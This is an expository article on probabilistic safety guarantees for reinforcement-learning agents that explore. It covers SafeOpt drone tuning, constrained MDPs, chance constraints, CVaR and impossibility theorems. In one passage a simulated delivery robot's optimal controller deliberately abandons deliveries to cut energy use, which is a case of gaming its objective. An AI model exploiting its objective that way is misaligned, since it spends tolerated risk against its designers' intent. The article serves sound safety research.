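# Probabilistic safety guarantees for agents that learn by exploring

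## Learning by trial when some trials do harm

Safe exploration means learning by trying actions while keeping both those actions and the final behaviour within safety limits. It is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and observing the results, and it overlaps with control engineering, where engineers have long tuned machines by experiment. The difficulty is that the learner has to act before it knows what its actions do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proved that under certain conditions a learner can explore and, with high probability, never break a stated safety limit.

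### A drone that tunes its own controller

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two numbers, called gains, in the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor. At each instant the controller commanded a tilt equal to k₁ times the position error plus k₂ times the speed. Good gains depended on things the team could not model well, including time delays and a proprietary on-board controller, so they could score a pair only by flying the drone with it. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone was told to move one metre. The team laid out a grid of 10,000 pairs, some of which were certain to cause a crash, and knew in advance of one pair that kept the drone stable but performed badly.

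Such work usually uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. On this grid, the standard version would have started with the pair whose predicted score was most uncertain, which makes the drone unstable. The team instead used SafeOpt, which tries only settings that are safe with high probability under its model. In thirty flights it tried no setting below the safety threshold, and it ended with a smooth, fast controller.

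In the field's terms, the agent is the system that observes and acts. Its state is the drone's position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt, and its action is the tilt it commands next. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Here, the policy is the formula with gains k₁ and k₂, so each pair of gains gives a different policy. The reward is a score for each step, which is lower when the drone is far from its target or makes large control inputs. An episode is one flight, from start to reset.

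A safety constraint is a condition that must hold whatever the reward. In the 2015 flights it was a minimum score, chosen because an unstable drone scores badly if the flight lasts long enough. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, then separated safety from performance, because an aggressive controller can track its target closely on average and still overshoot and break a limit. They write each constraint as g(a) ≥ 0, where a stands for the settings and g might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. The engineers don't know g beforehand, so they can't remove all the unsafe settings from the grid before exploring.

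### The problem in two formulas

The standard mathematical model of an agent in a world is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total:

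maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here t counts time steps and E is the average over everything random in the world and in the policy. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), which might be 1 when the drone hits something and 0 otherwise, and a budget d:

maximise J(π) subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman also showed that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, because a mix of actions can sometimes exactly meet a limit that any fixed rule would break.

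The second formula limits an average. If c counts crashes and d is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one flight out of a hundred is acceptable. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the constraint, including stricter ones such as a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and limits that apply at every step.

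The drone's learning problem is simpler than a full decision process because the learner picks one setting per flight and the drone then returns to its starting point, so no choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SafeOpt, considers only problems of this kind, which allowed simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. This simplification depends on the reset, and a drone that has hit a wall does not start its next flight in the same condition as its last.

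### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

If the constrained formula describes only the finished product, it restricts only the policy the agent ends with. An engineer could satisfy it by wrecking forty drones during training, as long as the final policy stays within budget. Some respectable methods work this way. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called learning with crash constraints, in which experiments may fail and return no score, and the learner uses the failures to steer away from the bad region. The parameters it finally recommends must succeed with at least a chosen probability. This approach is sensible for a cheap robot in a padded cage.

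Learning from harmful mistakes is a poor method when the trials involve a patient, and safe exploration rules it out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the problem as building agents that respect safety constraints "also during the initial learning period". *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement formally. The policy πₙ that the agent uses in episode n must meet the cost budget for every n, from the first episode to the last. The requirement on reward is much weaker, and the agent may perform badly for as long as it needs to, provided that it stays safe.

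Ordinary exploration methods don't try to avoid harmful actions. As Amodei and colleagues point out, the common ones either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. A more purposeful explorer could do more harm than a random one, since it can follow a bad plan consistently. Designers often hard-code safeguards, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, regardless of its policy. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers can list them, but nobody can list everything that could go wrong for an agent running a power grid.

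Altman's constrained processes supplied the framework for the theory in 1999. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel required an agent to stay, with high probability, where it could still recover from any state it visited, though safe policies of that kind do not always exist. SafeOpt followed in 2015. Sui and colleagues tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and the drone flights were its first use on a real robot. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety and called it arguably the most studied of them. Bayesian optimization has since become routine in control engineering, where Stenger and colleagues count 110 studies of tuning on physical hardware, only some of which use safe methods. Researchers have also moved from tuning a couple of gains to learning whole policies.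 Wendl and colleagues report that methods with safety proofs often struggle to scale to complex tasks, and that methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns. In their own method, the agent switches to a policy known in advance to be acceptably safe when its predicted costs approach the budget.

### Chance and ignorance

Two flights of the drone with the same gains get different scores, mostly because the drone never starts from exactly the same spot. The score for gains nobody has tried is also uncertain because of a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can say whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and more information will not help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary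 settles the matter. Uncertainty that comes from chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from ignorance is called epistemic.

Wendl and colleagues build the distinction between chance and ignorance into their model of the world. The next state equals f(s, a) plus a random disturbance, which represents chance. Ignorance concerns f, and they represent it by the set of all functions that remain plausible given the data. Exploration can reduce this ignorance by narrowing the set, but it doesn't reduce the disturbance, so some risk remains however long the agent learns.

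Early in learning, ignorance tends to be the main source of risk. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats every interaction as exploratory, even one the agent makes with no intention of learning, because an agent unsure of the dynamics can't be sure what any action will do. The common remedy is for the agent to be pessimistic and treat an action as safe only if it would be safe under every model that is still plausible.

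The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that what counts as reducible depends on what the learner can measure. If the model were given the drone's exact starting position, it could predict part of the scatter in the scores that had seemed random. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for more concepts than two terms can distinguish. The distinction is still useful for safety guarantees with a refinement from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who separate not knowing which function in the chosen class is right from having chosen a class that doesn't contain the right function. More flights reduce the first kind of ignorance, and the model's error bars shrink to match. But if the class is wrong, the error bars can shrink around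 a wrong answer.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Every probabilistic safety guarantee has four parts: an event, its probability, the period covered, and the assumptions. In the 2016 theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the event is that every setting the algorithm tries satisfies every constraint, g(a) ≥ 0. Its probability is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance the user allows, over the noisy data collected, that the model's error bars miss the true values somewhere. Under the theorem's assumptions, a violation can happen only if the error bars miss, so the chance of any violation in the whole run is also at most δ. The guarantee covers every trial, however many there are. It assumes that the starting settings are safe, that large measurement errors are rare, and that performance and safety vary regularly enough as the settings change, to a degree the user must be able to state as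 a number. If δ is 0.01, an engineer may fairly call the drone "safe with 99% probability".

Suppose now that the 99% applies to each flight separately. If flights are independent, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 26% in thirty flights and 95% in three hundred. Per-trial guarantees like this are in current use. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm under a guarantee that, with 99.9% confidence, the next setting is safe with probability at least 90%. None of the twenty trials produced a violation. The theorem alone gave no reason to expect this, since allowing a 10% chance of violation in each of twenty trials adds up to more than 100%. The result suggests that the method is cautious, but the stated guarantee provides almost no assurance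 for the whole run.

The event that the probability refers to can shift just as easily. In the 2015 flights, a setting counted as safe if its underlying score, with the flight-to-flight scatter averaged out, stayed above the threshold. Much of that scatter was physical, caused by differences in where the drone started, so a particular flight could go badly even with a setting that was safe in the theorem's sense. A 99% probability that a setting is safe is therefore different from a 99% probability that a particular flight will be safe, and neither accounts for an overheating battery if no constraint involves the battery.

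The 99% can refer to different sources of randomness. In the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the drone is fixed but unknown, and an adversary could even have chosen it within the stated limits. The randomness comes from the noisy measurements. Tokmak and colleagues instead treat the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution that the user specifies. Under that assumption, 99% describes a population of hypothetical drones, and the actual drone may be one of the unusual ones. They acknowledge that this approach allows more freedom in modelling but gives up worst-case guarantees.

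People who repeat the guarantee are most likely to leave out its assumptions, which in practice often fail to hold as written. SafeOpt's proof needs safety margins whose width is calculated from the regularity number. Stenger and colleagues report that most applications instead use a fixed rule of thumb, typically two or three standard deviations, which often invalidates the guarantee even where the resulting behaviour is usefully cautious. They also cite a case in which badly chosen model settings led to actual safety violations. The original drone flights used the rule of thumb too, with a width of two. Their thirty clean trials are encouraging evidence about one drone and one grid, but they cannot replace the missing proof, because a procedure that broke the limit in one flight out of twenty would still complete thirty flights without a violation about a fifth of the time.

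## What the stated probability refers to

Limits on the probability of a violation come from industrial planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) proposed them for making decisions over time under uncertainty. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) explains that a plan may violate its constraints, but only up to specified probability limits. Some violation is tolerated because meeting a constraint whatever happens may be too costly or even impossible, as Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) note in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. By 1965, the limit could also apply to the joint probability of several uncertain events, as in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*. An agent that must stay safe at every step of a long task needs this joint form.

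### Five forms of the constraint

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use chance constraints alongside limits on average and extreme costs. The table shows what each form permits at ε = 0.01 for an agent that learns over 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

| Constraint | Requirement | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[total cost of an episode] ≤ d | Any pattern of costs that averages at most d per episode |
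| Chance constraint at each step | P(violation at step t) ≤ ε, for every t | Up to 10,000 unsafe steps, on average |
| Joint chance constraint over a trajectory | P(violation at any step of the episode) ≤ ε | Up to ten episodes with a violation, on average |
| Chance constraint over the whole learning run | P(violation at any step of any episode) ≤ ε | A violation in one learning run out of a hundred |
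| Conditional value at risk | Average total cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes ≤ d | Any costs, if the worst 1% of episodes average at most d |

If a crash costs 10 units and the expected-cost limit is 1 unit per episode, an agent that crashes in every tenth episode and otherwise does no damage meets the limit exactly. An agent that scrapes a wall in every episode, at 1 unit per scrape, also meets it. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy such a limit with a violation in every trajectory, as long as the total cost of the violations is small enough.

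Kushwaha and colleagues describe the usual way to make an expected cost equal a probability, which is to charge a cost of 1 for entering a failure state and nothing otherwise. If the episode ends there, the agent can incur the cost only once, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. This is no longer true if the cost is discounted. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step satisfies a limit of 0.01. A designer who wants to limit the probability of failure therefore has to leave the failure cost undiscounted.

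### How small risks add up

Risk accumulates over the steps of an episode. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 0.001 probability of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A designer who wants a total risk of at most 0.01 for the episode can set a risk limit for each step using Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Dividing 0.01 evenly over 1,000 steps gives a limit of 0.00001 per step. If the same 0.01 has to cover a learning run of 1,000 such episodes, the limit falls to one in a hundred million per step.

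Boole's inequality holds whether or not the steps are independent, but it can greatly overstate the risk when they are not. Wachi and colleagues write the sum of the step probabilities as the expected number of unsafe steps. Imagine a drone that takes fifty steps to get out of a forbidden zone once a gust has blown it in. An average of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode then means one incursion in about 5,000 episodes, which is a fiftieth of the risk the designer allowed, and the drone has probably given up performance to achieve it. If the steps were independent, the bound would be almost exact. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) describes the approximation as especially conservative over long periods.

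A joint limit may be impossible to meet for a system that never stops. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, which is one reason engineers often set a limit for each step instead. But *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that the total risk can stay below ε if the chance of a first violation shrinks fast enough over time, for instance because the disturbances die away. Users of a drone that must fly in gusty weather indefinitely may have to settle for a limit on the long-run rate of violations.

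Risk also accumulates across learning episodes, even if every policy used meets the cost budget, as Wendl and colleagues require. If the budget allows an average of 0.01 crashes per episode, the expected number of crashes over 1,000 episodes can still be as high as ten. Even this protection is rare among methods that limit expected cost. Wachi and colleagues catalogue several methods that learn by interacting under such a limit, but only one has a safety guarantee that covers training. Several others have a guarantee that starts once learning has converged.

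### The average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits how often violations occur, regardless of their size. Suppose that of a hundred drone flights, 95 cause no damage, four cause €100 of damage each and one causes €10,000. If the constraint is that damage may exceed €100 in at most 5% of flights, the drone passes, because only 1% of its flights exceed that amount. It would also pass if the worst flight had caused €1 million of damage.

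Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Here the worst 5% are the five damaging flights, with an average of €2,080, against €104 for all hundred. With the million-euro accident the figure rises to just over €200,000. For a random loss Z the general formula, which Nemirovski and Shapiro give with α for ε, is

CVaR(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / ε }

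The minimum occurs where τ is the value at risk, the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. The formula takes that level and adds the average excess beyond it, divided by ε because only a fraction ε of outcomes lies in the tail.

The average of the worst cases can't be lower than the level at which the worst cases begin, so keeping CVaR below a limit also keeps the probability of exceeding that limit to at most ε. Engineers therefore use CVaR as a substitute for a chance constraint. They also use it because it is often convex, meaning that a point midway between two acceptable settings is also acceptable, which makes the best setting much easier to find. The substitute is more cautious than the chance constraint it replaces. For an all-or-nothing event such as a crash, limiting CVaR is just another way of limiting the crash probability p, because CVaR equals p/ε when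 a crash counts as 1, a safe flight counts as 0, and p is below ε.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

All these limits describe what happens when a policy runs. An agent that has learned its policy from data also faces the risk that the data were misleading. A typical guarantee therefore has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the policy's violation probability is at most ε". Lu and Yi (2026) prove a guarantee of this form in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, where a violation means that a trajectory's discounted cost exceeds a budget. They write δ for the tolerated risk, which is ε above, and ζ for the probability that the bound fails, which is δ above.

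Suppose δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. If the data were misleading, the theorem gives no information about the policy, and the only safe assumption is that it will fail. The total chance of a violation is then at most

δ + (1 − δ)ε = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 0.06. An engineer who reports this policy as "99% safe" has left out the larger part of the risk. Cutting ε to 0.0001 would still leave a total of 5%.

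Reducing δ is usually much cheaper than reducing ε. One method that shows this is the scenario approach, in which the planner draws N random cases, such as N different gusts, and looks for the best plan that meets the constraint in all of them. For convex problems with m quantities to choose, Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result that the plan will have a violation probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

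N ≥ (2m/ε) log(12/ε) + (2/ε) log(2/δ) + 2m

With 200 quantities and both probabilities at 0.01, this comes to 285,063 cases. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million adds fewer than 2,000 cases, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. A designer who can draw independent samples at will therefore has little reason to accept a δ of 0.05. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001, however, raises the number to nearly 3.8 million.

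The probability of a confidence failure, δ, and the tolerated risk, ε, also accumulate differently. If the policy stays fixed, δ applies once, to one data set, while ε applies in every episode. If the agent keeps learning, δ can accumulate too, because each new confidence set adds another chance of being wrong unless the proof covers all the sets together.

### Fixed worlds and random worlds

The SafeOpt theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues treats the drone as fixed but unknown, which makes it a frequentist guarantee. The guarantee of Tokmak and colleagues is Bayesian because it treats the unknown function as a random draw from a probability distribution. This distribution is called a prior because it describes how plausible each possible function was before any data were collected.

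Bayesian and frequentist guarantees can differ widely. Consider a hypothetical factory that makes 99 sturdy drones for every fragile one, and a learning method that always keeps the sturdy drones safe and always crashes the fragile ones. If the prior matches the factory's output, a Bayesian can correctly say that the method is safe with probability 99%. A frequentist guarantee of 99% would be false, because it must hold for each drone the assumptions allow, and a fragile drone always crashes. The Bayesian figure might reasonably satisfy the buyer of a large fleet, but it is less useful to someone standing under one drone without knowing whether it is sturdy.

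The frequentist reading also has a weakness, because it describes only how often a procedure would succeed if someone repeated the data collection many times. It does not give the probability that this particular confidence set contains the truth, which is what most users want to know. A Bayesian can state that probability, but it depends on the prior, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a drone has made 100 flights without a crash. If every crash rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start, the chance of a crash on the next flight is 1 in 102, or about 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when no particular information is available, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with events that have not yet occurred, warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions and recommends building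 the available knowledge into the prior. For a new kind of machine, there may be little such knowledge.

### Safe on average, or safe with these data

Some guarantees average over the data as well. The policy an agent learns from data set D has a violation probability V(D). An average guarantee bounds the mean of V(D) over all the data sets the agent might have collected. A data-specific guarantee requires V(D) ≤ ε for all but a fraction δ of those data sets.

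An average risk of 0.01 could mean that every data set leads to a policy with a 1% risk. It could also mean that 99 data sets in 100 lead to a policy that never fails and the remaining one leads to a policy that always fails. The difference matters because an agent usually collects one data set and then uses the resulting policy many times. In the first case, a thousand flights would lead to about ten crashes whatever the data. In the second, there would be a 99% chance of no crashes and a 1% chance that every flight crashes.

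Each kind of guarantee can be converted into a weaker version of the other. The calculation that gave 0.06 turns a data-specific guarantee into an average one, with a bound of δ + (1 − δ)ε. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, if the mean of V(D) is at most η, then V(D) exceeds ε for at most a fraction η/ε of data sets. An average risk of 0.001 therefore gives at least 90% confidence at ε = 0.01. Reaching 99% confidence at that ε this way requires an average risk of 0.0001.

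### Why joint constraints are hard to optimise

The joint chance constraint is the form in the table closest to what people usually mean by a safe episode, yet most of the research uses expected costs. One obstacle to using the joint constraint is that often the only way to measure the probability is to simulate many trajectories and count the failures, which takes too much computation when ε is small. Another is that the set of acceptable policies is generally not convex. For example, a car can pass a tree on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes hits the tree.

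According to Schmid and colleagues, joint constraints pose a particular difficulty because they depend on the past. The standard way to solve a decision process is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each state, so the present state must contain everything that matters. Under a joint constraint, that includes whether a violation has already happened, because a single violation makes the whole episode unsafe. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues add one binary variable to the state, which starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. Its expected final value is exactly the probability of a safe trajectory. They then give safety a weight λ in the objective, solve the problem by dynamic programming, and adjust λ until the policy is just safe enough. The optimal solution may be to choose at random between two fixed policies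 at the start of the episode. Cordiano and colleagues extend the method to tasks without an end by adding a second variable that equals 1 only at the moment of the first violation. Both methods avoid Boole's inequality, but they rely on a model of how the system behaves, which a learning agent doesn't yet have.

An exact solution can also produce unwanted behaviour. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability at least 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. Failed deliveries used little energy, so the standard optimal controller deliberately abandoned some deliveries and took a long, safe route for the rest. When failing reduces energy use, the optimal policy uses up all of the tolerated risk. The paper proposes counting only the energy used on successful trajectories,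 on the grounds that energy saved by a crashed quadcopter has no value. In 1,000 simulations, this lowered the average energy use of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. The original controller is acceptable where a violation means an office at 26 °C instead of 23 °C. Where a violation means a crash, a designer should check how the controller uses the tolerated failure probability ε.

Without a model, the agent can improve its policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise a quantity fastest. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe was the first explicit gradient for the probability of a safe trajectory:

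∇P(safe) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability with which the policy chose the action it took, and G is 1 if every step of the episode was safe and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore makes the actions of safe episodes more likely. An episode with a violation contributes nothing to this estimate, so an agent that fails in nearly every episode at first has almost nothing to learn from. The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues replaces G at each step with an estimate of the chance of staying safe from then on, provided the episode has been safe so far, so the agent can also learn from the steps before an episode's first violation.

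These gradients made it practical to train for joint safety, but the agent can still behave unsafely during training. Chen and colleagues prove that the probability of a safe trajectory, averaged over the iterations of learning, is high enough in the limit of many iterations. This guarantee allows any finite number of disastrous iterations at the beginning. The proof also assumes that the agent nearly optimises its policy at each iteration, but in the experiments it took only a single gradient step.

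Lu and Yi come closer to a data-specific guarantee for a joint constraint. Their method tracks the remaining cost budget and works backwards from the end to compute the probability of exceeding it from each state. Where the transition probabilities are uncertain, it uses the worst values consistent with the samples. One set of samples can then certify any policy, including one chosen after looking at the data. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved". The number of samples needed for safety grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which some policy beats the required risk, and Lu and Yi prove that no method can do much better. But the learner must be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state, including the dangerous ones, which a simulator allows but safe exploration does not. The proof also assumes a solver for the optimisation problem, so it establishes how much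 data the task needs but not how to do the computation.

### Checking the number by counting

A user who doubts a theoretical guarantee can run the policy many times and count the violations. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability after n runs without a violation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for any n above 30. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, since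 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate.

The rule is a guarantee with two probabilities, where ε is 3/n and δ is 0.05. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the limit only to about 4.6/n, but making ε small takes many more trials. To support a failure probability of one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, which for the drone's five-second flights would mean almost six months of continuous flying. The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use, and the policy must not change between them.

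A learning agent breaks the last condition because its policy changes as it learns. The drone's thirty clean flights in 2015 would support a bound of about 10% on the failure probability if the gains had been the same each time, but the experiment was meant to change them. A developer can freeze a policy and test it before allowing the next update, and Lu and Yi's second algorithm validates each policy it accepts on fresh trajectories. At ε = 0.01, such testing takes about 300 clean episodes per policy, all run before anyone knows whether the policy is safe. Each new test also brings another 5% chance of passing a policy that just misses the standard. An agent that updates after every episode gets only one trial of each policy, and at 95% confidence, one clean trial is compatible with a failure probability as high as 95%.

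## Why every guarantee needs assumptions made in advance

An agent that changes its policy after every episode can't establish safety by counting failures over many trials of the same policy, so it needs another reason to believe that an untried action is safe. Past data can provide that reason only if there is a link between the actions already tried and the new one, such as a rule that similar actions have similar results. The agent can't learn this link from the data alone, because the data don't cover the untried actions. Someone has to assume the link in advance, and several theorems show what happens without such an assumption.

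### Heaven or hell

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents an example from earlier work by Marcus Hutter. An agent has two actions, A and B, and lives in one of two worlds. In one world, every later reward is 0 after A and 1 after B. In the other, the effects of A and B are swapped. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

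Theorists measure failure by regret, which is the total reward of the best policy for the actual world minus the agent's total reward. Learning succeeds if regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. An agent that starts with A has a regret of about T in one world and 0 in the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the agent picks A with probability p, its expected regret is pT in one world and (1 − p)T in the other, and the larger of these is at least T/2. For the same reason, no agent can guarantee a better than even chance of avoiding hell whichever world it is in.

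The argument has four premises: both worlds are possible, the agent sees nothing that favours either one before it chooses, it must choose A or B, and it can't undo the result. A designer who wants a guarantee has to make at least one of these premises false, though each way of doing so can still be insufficient. Knowing which action is harmful rules out one of the worlds, and a warning sign lets the agent tell them apart. A harmless third action lets it wait, and a reset makes hell temporary.

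### Safe actions that teach nothing

SafeOpt relies partly on the harmless third action, since it starts from settings the user already knows are safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies when such a start is enough. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action a, incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and receives a noisy measurement of a safety function g(a), which must not fall below zero. The learner is not given g, but it is given a class of functions that contains g and a few actions that are safe under every function in the class.

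Suppose the action a is the position of a dial and g(a) = w·a, where w is an unknown number that may be positive or negative. Turning the dial is safe in only one direction, which depends on the sign of w. The only position known to be safe is zero, where g is zero whatever w is. However many rounds the learner leaves the dial there, it observes only noise and learns nothing about w.

The general result applies when a set P of actions has three properties. Every action in P is safe. For every action outside P, the class contains a function that agrees with g everywhere on P but makes that action unsafe. The best action in P has a loss at least c higher than the best safe action overall. A learner that must be safe in every round can then never leave P, even if it has learned g exactly on P. Its regret therefore grows by at least c per round and is at least cT after T rounds. With c = 0.1,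 the regret after a thousand rounds is at least 100.

Requiring safety in every round makes the problem much harder. Sridharan and Yoo show that if violations only have to average out to zero in the long run, the learner can play any action that might be safe and learn from its mistakes. Otherwise, it needs a better starting set of actions known to be safe. For a linear constraint in n dimensions, where the learner knows that every action within distance b of zero is safe, their algorithm has a regret bound of order (n/b)√T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so halving b doubles the bound.

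### Unfamiliar situations

An agent may also be unable to learn when to take other actions, even if it always has a safe one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that sees an input x in each round and either abstains or commits. Abstaining earns 0 and gives the agent no information. Committing means following a previously trained policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well on one fully familiar input, and ‖x‖ is the distance of x from that input. The reward for committing has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance.

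Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. The first theorem says that committing in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret. For the proof, let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the first commitment costs at least L‖x‖ − 1. Averaging over the possible inputs gives

E[regret] ≥ L · E[‖x‖] − 1

which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. That can happen even when most inputs are fairly close. If the chance of an input beyond distance R is 1/R for every R above 1, half of all inputs lie within distance 2, yet the average distance is infinite. The theorem depends on such a distribution. If no input lies further away than 10, the first commitment costs less than 10L, and an agent with enough time can earn that back.

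The second theorem shows that caution can fail too. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and a coin toss picks one of two reward functions. Committing always earns 1 under the benign function and 1 − L‖x‖ under the harmful one, or 1 − LT at this distance. Both functions give 1 at the familiar input and respect the limit L, so the agent can't use its prior knowledge to tell them apart. If the agent ever commits, it has to do so before learning which function applies, and with probability ½ it loses LT − 1. If it never commits, with probability ½ it gives up a reward of 1 in each of T rounds. Its expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, both of which grow linearly with T.

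In this construction the inputs lie further away the longer the run is. For any fixed distribution of independent inputs, Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm with sublinear regret. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input and abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes, and in each cube it commits and averages the rewards until the average is so low that committing there is almost certainly harmful. From then on it abstains in that cube. If n numbers describe an input, the expected regret is at most of order

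T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

The left-hand term is the loss from learning inside the ball, and the right-hand term is the reward lost by abstaining outside it. The algorithm scales poorly with n because it may have to test every cube, and each extra dimension multiplies the number of cubes. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the average loss from learning per round is T^(−1/(n+2)). Reducing this to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds when n is 2 and a trillion when n is 10.

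Unlike SafeOpt, which waits for evidence of safety, the algorithm commits inside the ball until the evidence shows harm. One commitment can lose roughly L ln T, or about 14L in a run of a million rounds. The theorem therefore limits total loss but doesn't rule out violations. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss.

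### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers a far more general learner, which can't rule out in advance any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard of success, asymptotic optimality, compares the value of the agent's policy, meaning its expected discounted future reward, with the value of the best policy from the same point onwards. Rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1 in every computable world, the gap between these values goes to zero, and weakly so if the gap's average over time does. Both definitions ignore past mistakes, so an agent already in hell is acting optimally, since no policy could do better there.

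The proof needs one condition on the actual world, called the No Heaven assumption: the value of the agent's future must not approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward any number of times, as long as its rewards don't become almost maximal permanently.

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action that a program could specify, such as steering off the road for ten seconds, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent takes one such course from one such situation only five times. There is a computable world exactly like the actual one until the sixth time, after which every reward is maximal. Nothing the agent has seen conflicts with that world. If it lived there, one more try would raise its value to 1, but the value of the policy it follows would stay some distance below 1 for ever.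 The agent would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in every computable world. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

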